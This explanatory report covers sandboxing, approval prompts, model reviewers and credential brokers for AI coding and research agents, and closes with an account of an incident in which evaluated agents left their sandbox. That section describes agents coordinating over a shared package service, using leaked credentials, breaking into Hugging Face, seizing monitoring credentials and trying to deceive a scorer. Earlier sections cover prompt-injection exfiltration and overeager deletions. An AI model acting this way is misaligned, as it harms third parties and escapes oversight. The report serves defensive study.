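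Claude Code can also let a command use a password or access token without reading it. If the developer masks her GitHub token, commands get a placeholder instead. When a command sends a request to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token. The command can log in, but neither its output nor the model's context contains the token. This solves much of the problem of giving a coding agent a key to upload software, because the key can go only to the hosts the developer names.

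Masking requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, which Anthropic still labels experimental, and the developer has to list every secret herself. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks a masked file completely, so tools that log in with that file stop working. On Linux, if she masks only part of a file and her search pattern finds nothing, Claude Code leaves the whole file readable by default. She can choose to block it instead, which seems wiser for any file that might contain a live key.

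### When a command needs more

If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. In manual mode, the developer sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed". In auto mode, a separate model decides whether to allow it. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the command runs with no prompt.

A standing rule can also approve a retry outside the sandbox, where the domain list doesn't apply. If the developer has allowed all curl commands so that she isn't prompted for each one, that rule covers curl's retries too. She can prevent this by turning off unsandboxed retries, though some tools will then stop working.

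Codex asks before it edits files outside the workspace or uses the network. Developers can also give it full access, which removes the sandbox and the approval prompts. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access and had not turned on automatic review. Sottiaux described them as honest mistakes by the model, so a sandbox is useful even when nobody is attacking the agent.

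### What developers do with approval prompts

Until 2026, approval prompts were Claude Code's main safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default that required approval for every file write and shell command. A sandbox removes the need for many of these prompts, and Claude Almanac's *Claude Code Security and Sandbox* cites an 84% reduction in prompts during testing.

Users approve 97% of the prompts that remain, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands.

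Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands automatically. Anthropic also reports that 43% had a rule for a language such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether this means 43% of all users or only of those with rules. Such a rule has the same gap as the Python rule in the finance example. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

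Anthropic then tested how well people notice a bad command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| Decision on the dangerous command | Number |
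|---|---|
| Both the tester and the model blocked it | 137 |
| Only the model blocked it | 800 |
| Only the tester blocked it | 6 |
| Neither blocked it | 110 |

Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also became less attentive as they worked, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

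The participants were using a test environment and had no files of their own to lose, so developers on their own machines may well be more careful than 13.6% suggests. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the product that did better. Still, the gap is so large that ordinary prompts look like a weak control, especially late in a long session.

A survey by university researchers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), suggests the same. The researchers questioned developers who use coding agents, recruiting them in August and September through social media, referrals and the research platform Prolific. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast answers and other unreliable responses.

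Of the 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that chance could easily explain. Reviewing the finished code would not reveal these actions, since a command can read a password file without changing the program.

The share who often approved requests without close review varied with the type of action. It was some 36% for internet access or the use of outside tools, and 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files. Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact changes to the code, less often approved sensitive reads and destructive commands without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A prompt that listed the files a command would open might help for the same reason, though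 the harness often can't produce such a list for a script.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to check actions less, so checking may be weakest where agents do the most.

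The sample doesn't represent all developers, and people may not describe their own habits accurately. "Often" approving one of seven types of action is also an easy threshold to meet, and some quick approvals are sensible. The 61% is best read as evidence that careful code review can't replace controls on actions, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions developers let through.

### Models that review the agent

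Both companies now offer a second model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. It reviews tool calls before they run and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

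Codex's auto-review has a narrower role. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which routine actions run in a sandbox and the reviewer checks only requests to go beyond it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

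The companies' main figures come from different tests, so they can't show which reviewer is better:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 9 times as long between them as under the old default | About 200 times fewer stops than with manual approval |
| False alarms | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | At most 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Dangerous actions missed | 11% of commands in the study with paid testers | 0.7% of synthetic prompt-injection cases, or 9.8% with deletions and data tampering included |
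| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports the longer gap between interruptions. The false-alarm rate and the 17% figure date from March, when gu-log (2026) reported the sample sizes. An overeager action is one that the agent takes to finish its task but that the user didn't want. Anthropic's engineering team has described several of its own cases, including one in which the agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

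With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has changed the reviewer since March, so the current rate may differ. A false alarm rate of 0.4% means about one false alarm in every 250 tool calls. A quick first check missed fewer overeager actions (6.6%) but raised false alarms on 8.5% of calls. The full system misses more of these actions but causes far fewer interruptions.

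OpenAI's 0.9% figure is an upper limit on false alarms because it counts every denial of something a user had approved. Users approve many things without reading them, so some of those denials may have been correct.

Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, though less conclusively. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

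Anthropic commissioned the evaluation company Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, using 72 attack scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 succeeded with Codex's auto-review on and 137 with full access. Even with permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time. Most of Claude's advantage in this test therefore came from the models themselves, and the result provides little evidence of how well the reviewer works. OpenAI has updated auto-review since the test.

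Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled auto-review into approving commands, and that it can't guarantee security. It also doesn't review actions inside the sandbox. In the earlier example, Codex could read the salary spreadsheet under the standard settings without any review, because the read doesn't cross the sandbox boundary. Auto mode is more likely to catch such a read because it examines tool calls wherever they run, but it has to judge from the command and its context whether the user would mind.

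On plans where auto mode is the default, Claude Code therefore starts with a model reviewer and no operating-system sandbox, while Codex starts with a sandbox and asks the user about exceptions. Codex's default is sounder because a sandbox still limits the damage when a reviewer makes a mistake. Developers can also combine a sandbox with a model reviewer. OpenAI requires the sandbox and turns on auto-review for its own staff.

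### Containers and small virtual machines

A developer can also put the whole agent inside a separate environment. Anthropic considers the sandbox for shell commands insufficient on its own when nobody is supervising the agent, and suggests running the agent inside a container or virtual machine. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, November 2026), written for Kudelski Security, compares four tools that together cover the main designs: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell.

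A process-level sandbox such as nono restricts programs that otherwise run normally on the computer. It starts quickly and works with files in place. A container gives programs their own file system but shares the computer's kernel. A micro virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel, so code that takes control of that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine. Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use microVMs. NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026) describes how OpenShell combines Docker with the kernel's own limits on files and system calls.

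Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, rates microVMs as the strongest of these but the most complicated to operate. Pillar lists a start time of about 150 milliseconds for E2B's microVMs and 90 for Daytona's containers, so speed is no longer much of an objection to microVMs. Vaughan (2026) relays measurements in which Daytona exposed ten identifying details of the host computer to programs running inside it, such as the processor model and disk serial numbers, while E2B and Microsandbox exposed none.

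The safety of the developer's keys and the salary spreadsheet depends more on which folders she shares than on the type of kernel. A process-level sandbox usually starts with access to her whole disk and removes specific paths, so if she forgets about her SSH key, the agent can read it. A container or microVM starts with almost nothing, and she adds ~/shop, so a forgotten key stays out of reach. But if she shares her whole home directory for convenience, the agent can read the key even in the strongest virtual machine.

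OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own login. The cloud version of Codex reduces this risk by working in two phases. The setup phase has network access and any secrets the project needs. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user allows internet access.

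Separation also ends when other programs use the agent's files. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that in July 2026, Pillar found that trusted programs outside the sandbox could act on files that Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity wrote inside it. Cursor and OpenAI issued fixes, while Google lowered the severity of the two Antigravity findings and did not patch them. OpenAI now tells users to treat changes to scripts and startup files as sensitive, because someone may later run them outside the sandbox. A microVM doesn't remove this risk if the developer copies the project back to her laptop and runs it there.

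### What a company can require

A company with 5,000 laptops can't rely on each developer to choose good settings, so both products let administrators set them centrally. For Claude Code, the company can turn on the sandbox, prevent the program from starting without it, and forbid retrying commands outside it. It can also lock the list of permitted domains.

Developers can still exempt particular commands from the sandbox in their own settings, and Anthropic gives companies no central way to prevent most of these exemptions. A company that needs a firm boundary should therefore run the agent in a container or virtual machine that developers can't reconfigure.

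Codex can export its activity to a company's monitoring system, but this is off by default. When an administrator turns it on, the records include approval decisions, whether each came from the user or the configuration, and a snippet of each command's output, but they don't list every file a command opened. Only 41 of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

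A company can also decide who gets a coding agent. Goldman Sachs limits such tools to its engineers. This keeps shells away from staff who may be unable to judge a command, and it leaves fewer machines to configure and monitor. But engineers often have credentials for production systems, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though they were professionals. A company therefore most needs to restrict what an agent can read on engineers' laptops.

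## Microsoft's Researcher with Computer Use: keeping company data apart from a connected terminal

Researcher is an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that writes long reports from web pages and a company's own data. On 30 October 2025 Microsoft added an option called Computer Use, which gave Researcher a browser and a terminal on a temporary computer in Microsoft's cloud. This computer started with none of the user's files on it, unlike a laptop where a coding agent runs among the developer's own files.

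Microsoft retired the Computer Use option in Researcher on 1 July 2026 and pointed users to Copilot Cowork, an assistant with a very different design, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Computer Use moves from Researcher in Frontier to Copilot Cowork* (2026). The Researcher version is still worth studying because it gave an agent a shell and an internet connection while keeping company documents away from both by default.

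### Three conditions for exfiltration

An outsider can use an agent to steal data when the agent has access to private data, reads text that other people wrote, and can send data out. The attack needs all three conditions, which the writer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" (cited in Gold, 2026, *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*).

Suppose an analyst at a software company asks an agent to prepare her for a meeting with a customer. The agent reads the customer's website, a discussion forum, and an email in which her manager names the lowest price the company would accept. If a forum post contains a prompt injection and the agent follows it, the agent could send that price to a stranger. Blocking the agent's access to either the email or the forum would prevent this leak, as would limiting its output to the analyst's screen.

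A shell makes each condition easier to meet. One command can reach far more private data than a search query, and the agent can download whole datasets and software packages, which brings in more text from strangers. Some of these downloads may include programs that can steal data when they run, even if nothing has misled the model. Gold notes that unfamiliar software projects carried this risk long before coding agents existed.

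The way out changes most, because programs in a shell can open their own connections.

### A temporary machine in the cloud

*Introducing Researcher with Computer Use in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (gauravanand, 2025), Microsoft's launch post, describes the design. When the model needs to fill in a form or run code, Researcher starts a virtual machine on Windows 365, Microsoft's service for cloud PCs, and assigns it to that conversation. The machine receives the model's commands and returns screenshots and terminal output. It has no connection to the user's device or their company's internal network, and Microsoft discards it after the session.

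In one example, Researcher was asked which countries had gross savings above 35% of GDP in every year from 2001 to 2010. It downloaded a World Bank dataset in the terminal and filtered it with Python. Microsoft reports that Computer Use improved Researcher's results by 44% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, and by 6% on GAIA, a broader test of AI assistants. The post doesn't separate the terminal's contribution from the browser's.

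Each page the browser visits and each connection the terminal opens goes through a proxy. A classifier there checks whether the domain is safe, whether the request relates to the user's question, and whether the content is text, an image or other binary data. According to Microsoft's *Researcher with Computer Use admin configuration*, administrators can also choose to allow all websites, only the sites they list, or all sites except those they list.

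Microsoft says user credentials never move to or from the machine. If a site requires a login, the user takes control through a screen-sharing connection and signs in. The agent can then use the site without receiving the password. But the site presumably treats the browser as logged in for the rest of the session, so the agent can read what that account can read.

Turning on Computer Use also turned off Researcher's access to company data, which Microsoft calls "Work" in the menu of sources.

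| Measure | Condition it limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, temporary machine | Private data | Anything that arrives during the session |
| Work data off | Private data | The user's prompt, and sites where the user signs in |
| Credentials kept off the machine | Private data | Access through a site that is already logged in |
| Lists of allowed or blocked sites | Untrusted text and the way out | Hostile text on allowed sites, and data sent to them |
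| Classifier on each connection | Mainly the way out | Requests the classifier misjudges |
| User confirmation of sensitive actions | The way out | Harmful actions the user approves |

Switching off work data gives the most protection because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement during the session. It can't protect what the analyst types, so if she mentions the lowest price in her prompt, the price is in the model's context even with work data off.

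None of the measures removes untrusted text, since reading the web is Researcher's job. None of the classifier's checks, as gauravanand describes them, tests for the company's confidential information, so a request to a forum about the customer could pass all of them and still contain the price. The launch post also gives no figures for attacks blocked or false alarms, which makes the classifier hard to assess. Researcher also had a separate text browser, which gauravanand describes as an addition to the tools in the sandbox, without explaining whether the proxy covered it.

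### Switching work data on

According to Microsoft's *Introducing Researcher with Computer Use* (2025), the feature was available only to customers with a Copilot licence through Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. It was on by default, but it could use company data only if an administrator permitted the Work option and the user selected it. An eligible company that changed no settings therefore had a connected terminal without access to company data. Administrators could also restrict Computer Use to certain groups.

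When Work is on, Researcher can use the analyst's emails, chats, meetings and files. The search service should still apply her permissions, and the documents aren't stored on the virtual machine's disk, so a recursive grep there wouldn't find them. But the model that reads her email also reads the forum and writes commands for a connected machine, so it can copy the price from its context into a script or a web form. All three conditions hold. As with EchoLeak, the permission check doesn't prevent the leak, because the analyst is allowed to read the email.

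Microsoft's instructions for users weaken the default. They list turning on Work as an ordinary step, between selecting Computer Use and typing the prompt, and don't warn about combining the two. Two of the four suggested tasks, a reading list based on the user's projects and a presentation for a project review, are much less useful without company data, so many users would have had a good reason to select the riskier setting.

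The analyst could get most of the benefit by splitting the work into two sessions. Researcher would first study the customer on the web with Work off. She would then give its report to ordinary Copilot, with web search off, and ask it to add information from her emails. Text from the forum could still mislead Copilot, but the second session would have no terminal and fewer ways to send anything out. But Researcher couldn't use her emails to decide what to look up. Information-flow labels could in principle be more flexible, closing the terminal's connection only after the model has read something confidential.

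### What the audit covers

During a session, the user can watch a desktop view with screenshots, terminal output and the pages Researcher reads. This can help them catch obvious mistakes, but people delegate research so they can do something else. Anthropic's paid testers missed most dangerous commands even when prompted to decide.

According to gauravanand, browser actions and the files that Researcher delivers at the end of each turn are auditable. The list doesn't include terminal commands. Intermediate files don't persist outside the sandbox, which leaves less data behind but also destroys evidence. If a script wrote the price to a temporary file and sent it out, a reviewer might have only the browser actions and a normal-looking briefing.

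The proxy would be the best place to fill this gap, because it handles the terminal's connections as well as the browser's. If it logged each destination, the amount of data sent and the classifier's decision, a reviewer would know where to look. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes how Vercel Sandbox, the hosting company's service for running untrusted programs, gives customers more control. The service can forward selected requests to a proxy that the customer runs, which can record them, remove sensitive fields or refuse them. A company with confidential data should prefer this to a classifier it can't inspect, though it then has to write and maintain the rules.

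### Two failures in similar products

Two reports from October 2026 concern other products but are relevant to the same defences. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test by the security company Adversa AI in which a web page led GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, to send a file of production secrets to an outside server. GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability, saying the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

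GitHub's reply is somewhat convincing when a developer gives an agent one page to read, but it would make little sense for a research agent, which opens many pages the user has never seen. Heaton advises developers to keep approval prompts on when an agent reads unfamiliar material, but the prompt studies suggest this is a weak defence. Keeping the secrets off the machine, as Researcher's design did, would have been much more reliable. A local sandbox that blocked reads of the file should also have protected it.

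The other report concerns the network filter. Tuttle explains that a sandbox needs one because a microVM can keep a program away from the host computer, but a program with open internet access can still send out everything it can read. But Vercel gives sandboxes unrestricted internet access by default, so developers have to set the limits that Tuttle considers essential.

Even those limits may fail. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security start-up AIR found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent send data beyond its approved destinations. According to AIR, Vercel said it needed time to find a patch. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule it out.

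If Researcher's proxy had a similar flaw, a session with Work off would expose little beyond the prompt and any sites where the user had signed in, while a session with Work on could also expose the user's email. Keeping private data out of the session therefore protects a company even when the filter fails.

Gold thinks better models have made such precautions less urgent. He gives his coding agents access to production systems even though all three conditions hold, and compares them to new colleagues, who might also fall for a phishing message. Trajectory Labs' tests of Anthropic's latest models partly support him, but even at the low success rate in those tests, about nine of every 10,000 attempts would succeed, and attackers can easily repeat an attempt. Gold also limits his argument to agents working on trusted code, and calls opening a random GitHub project with this much access a "very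 bad idea". A research agent reads strangers' text in almost every session, so his argument doesn't justify giving it the same access.

### Credential brokers

An agent often needs a key to log in to a service. If the key is stored in a file or a setting inside the sandbox, every program there may be able to copy it, and a thief could use the copy long after the sandbox is gone. A credential broker avoids this by holding the key outside the sandbox and using it on the agent's behalf. Claude Code's masked tokens work this way on a developer's laptop.

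Tuttle describes Vercel's version, which is part of the firewall. When an agent has to upload test results, for example, its program sends the request without a key. The firewall, which runs outside the microVM, checks the destination, decrypts the request, adds the key and re-encrypts it all for the real service. The upload works, but a program that copied every file in the sandbox would not find the key.

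The broker can also limit what the agent does with the key. A company might allow requests that submit results to one address and refuse requests that read other records, even if the key permits both.

This works because the agent doesn't need to know the key, whereas a model has to read a contract to summarise it. If a broker logs the agent in to a document store, the store sends the contract into the sandbox, where any program that can read it can try to send it elsewhere. In the analyst's case, a broker would protect her email password but not the price in the email.

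A broker also can't make a powerful permission safe. Gold points out that an agent with full control of a production server can destroy it without seeing the SSH key that gave it access. His own vault protects keys less well than Vercel's firewall does. Commands can fetch a secret by name without showing it to the model, which helps keep keys out of logs and the model's context. But the agents can also read the value directly, so the vault wouldn't stop a misled agent from taking the keys.

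### The move to Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork gained its own version of Computer Use on 16 June 2026, two weeks before Microsoft retired the one in Researcher. Asböck (2026), in *Computer Use in the Researcher agent has been retired*, warns that the old option may still appear in some companies' accounts, so administrators should check. Asböck also notes that companies now pay for each use, whereas the Copilot licence covered the old feature.

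| | Researcher with Computer Use | Browser use in Copilot Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Default | On, with work data off | Off |
| Where the browser runs | A temporary virtual machine | Microsoft Edge on the user's device |
| Logins | The user signs in during the session | The user's existing logins |
| Site limits | Lists for the virtual machine | The company's rules for Edge |
| Audit | Browser actions and final files | Each browser task |

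In late August, Nopanen (2026) found in *Copilot Cowork browser use* that the feature was still in preview and somewhat unreliable. It works in a hidden Edge tab only while the user's browser session is active, so scheduled background tasks can't use it.

According to Microsoft, passwords and cookies stay in the user's copy of Edge and don't go to Cowork's servers. This resembles a credential broker and has the same limitation, since the agent can reach every site the user can. The change does solve a practical problem. One customer commented under gauravanand's post that the virtual machine couldn't open the company's dashboards because company policy blocked logins from outside devices. But the isolation that caused this problem also kept private data away from the agent.

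Cowork can meet all three conditions in one task. In Microsoft's example, Cowork prepares an expense report by collecting receipts from Outlook and filling in a form on a website. Nopanen asked it to run another agent in the browser, turn the output into a report and email it, in one conversation.

Before Cowork submits personal data or changes something, it shows the user a card to approve or reject. The company's data-loss rules for Edge also apply, and Microsoft records each browser task in the audit log, though it may not record every page. These controls cover the browser, but Cowork has other tools. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* reports that a sandbox failure could have exposed any mail, files and chats the agent could access.

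Microsoft told customers in its retirement notice that existing controls remained unchanged and that they didn't need to configure anything, which is true while browser use stays off. But the old site lists applied to a virtual machine that Cowork doesn't use, so a company should review its Edge rules before turning browser use on. An allowlist of only the expense system and a few other business sites would let Cowork handle routine forms while keeping it off most pages that strangers can write on, though hostile text could still arrive by email.

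## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: research agents with a shell

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their sandbox through a shared package service. They were looking for test answers and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had a shell but no direct internet access, like Codex in its standard mode on a laptop. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert two weeks before the intrusion, but staff had let the evaluation continue.

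The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

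### Packages through one service

OpenAI's research environment gave each run its own container with tools such as a shell and Python. OpenAI controlled the network separately from the container. When an agent needed a software package, its container requested it from Artifactory, JFrog's package manager, which OpenAI hosted internally. The container never contacted a public registry directly. Some tasks could also read web pages through a separate cache with central rules. OpenAI says the risks it had in mind were uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations, and too little information about which model had done what on the network.

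Packages were supposed to come only through Artifactory, which OpenAI used to make installation reliable and reduce direct outside connections. The service had its own internet access, agents could write to it as well as download from it, and agents that were meant to be isolated shared one copy. METR notes that Artifactory isn't designed to stop its users from seeing one another's activity. To control what each agent could access, it would also have had to identify the agent behind each request and refuse whatever that agent's task didn't need. Mintlify's ChromaFs does something similar when it builds a separate file tree for each reader.

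*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls this a classic failure of isolation. Horatau, a security engineer, is clearly right about the design. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that any mechanism shared between users could carry information between them. Many companies have a similar arrangement today. If a company blocks its agents from the internet but gives them all the same package mirror, ticket system or shared drive, their isolation depends on that service.

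### One credential for many agents

OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential, so the credential showed that a request came from a research agent but not which one. NIST's warning about shared credentials is especially relevant here because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents in early July.

Agents had been using the shared credential to leave each other messages. OpenAI dates the first to 12 May, when an agent in a training run couldn't reach a protein database file and left a note asking for it. Other agents found the notes and added their own. The credential already let them write to the service, so they didn't need to exploit a security flaw.

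Each agent's container was supposed to hold only the files for its own task, but the message board let agents read anything the others had posted. On 10 July one agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed on the internet, making them available to all the others. An administrator who checked only the contents of a single container would have badly underestimated that agent's access.

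By METR's count, about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. To find out which agent had written what, the investigators had to search the agents' transcripts, which recorded each command but not its time. They looked for the commands that had posted 100 randomly chosen messages, and estimated from this that the transcripts they had covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. If each run had used a separate credential, the service's own log could have shown which agent wrote each message, without a special investigation.

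The agents had the same problem. They chose their own names on the board, and on 13 July one of them posted under another's name by mistake and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR found at least 19 agents that published keys, and 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

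OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after discovering that agents had compromised Artifactory. But by 8 July agents had started another board on the rebuilt service, and this one required no credential. Removing a shared credential improves attribution only if the service also rejects anonymous requests.

### The alerts and what followed

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. Times are in UTC.

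| Date (2026) | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | The information did not lead to a wider response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
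| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
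| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies connected their investigations, and OpenAI went public on 21 July |

The alert of 27 June led responders to work out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. One likely reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so alerts about it are easy to dismiss.

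On 5 July the responders treated the compromise as a flaw in Artifactory. They blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog. But the leaders didn't know about the message board, or didn't grasp its importance, although one team had seen it in May and other responders eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these sightings as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) largely concedes this, accepting that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

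OpenAI reports no alert for the intrusion itself. Its 19 July alert concerned its own systems and came more than eight days after agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server. The companies made the connection by comparing records. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials OpenAI had found, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and an outside storage account that appeared in OpenAI's files. Two companies can match an incident this way only if both log specific identifiers.

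### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its security monitoring, in which a language model sorts through signals from many systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the correlation between signals, rather than any single event, revealed the agents.

The company then reconstructed about 17,600 actions, or 17,613 according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack. The method is described in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes at length (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). It had three main steps:

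1. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from an outside sandbox. A customer of the cloud company Modal was running this sandbox, and the agents had taken it over as a base.
2. Analysts used a language model to decode most of the encrypted material in those logs. They could then map the entries to shell commands and to answers submitted for the evaluation.
3. They matched these actions with Hugging Face's own records from its data-processing machines and its public interface, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups.

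The detailed record therefore came from a machine that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI owned. If the agents had deleted those logs, or if Hugging Face had reached the sandbox too late, it would have had to rely much more on its own platform logs, which could show what had happened on its machines but probably much less about what the agents were trying to do. The total also includes the two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, because it starts on 9 July.

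Commercial models refused to help with the analysis because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A company that plans to investigate its agents with a hosted model should test beforehand whether that model will analyze such logs.

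Even with a good log of the agents' actions, it was possible to misjudge their motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. Someone reading only the commands would probably not have discovered the agents' mistaken belief.

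### New sandboxes and network limits

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, which provide stronger isolation. That would not help much if the agents could still reach the same shared service, so OpenAI also removed Artifactory from this research environment and bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly.

OpenAI is also adding two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. If each layer had a one-in-100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail together only once in 10,000 cases. But if both layers trusted the same service, a flaw in that service could defeat them together, and the second layer would add little protection. It is hard to judge from outside whether the layers are as independent as OpenAI intends.

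New sensors on the host machines will look for unusual behaviour and attempts to gain extra privileges. Recording from outside the container is harder for an agent to tamper with, but the sensors need protection too. On 19 July the agents took control of a host and obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors.

Stricter isolation also leaves more tasks that an agent can't complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many may have been impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop, which seems necessary if the sandbox is tighter.

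### Chain-of-thought monitoring

A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. In chain-of-thought monitoring, another model reads this text along with the agent's tool calls and looks for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around a safeguard. The reasoning can reveal much more than the commands do. A request to list the contents of a package service looks routine, but one agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be outside its task.

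OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents this way, but not the evaluations in this incident. It now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps took the full time, the pause would come an hour after the flag.

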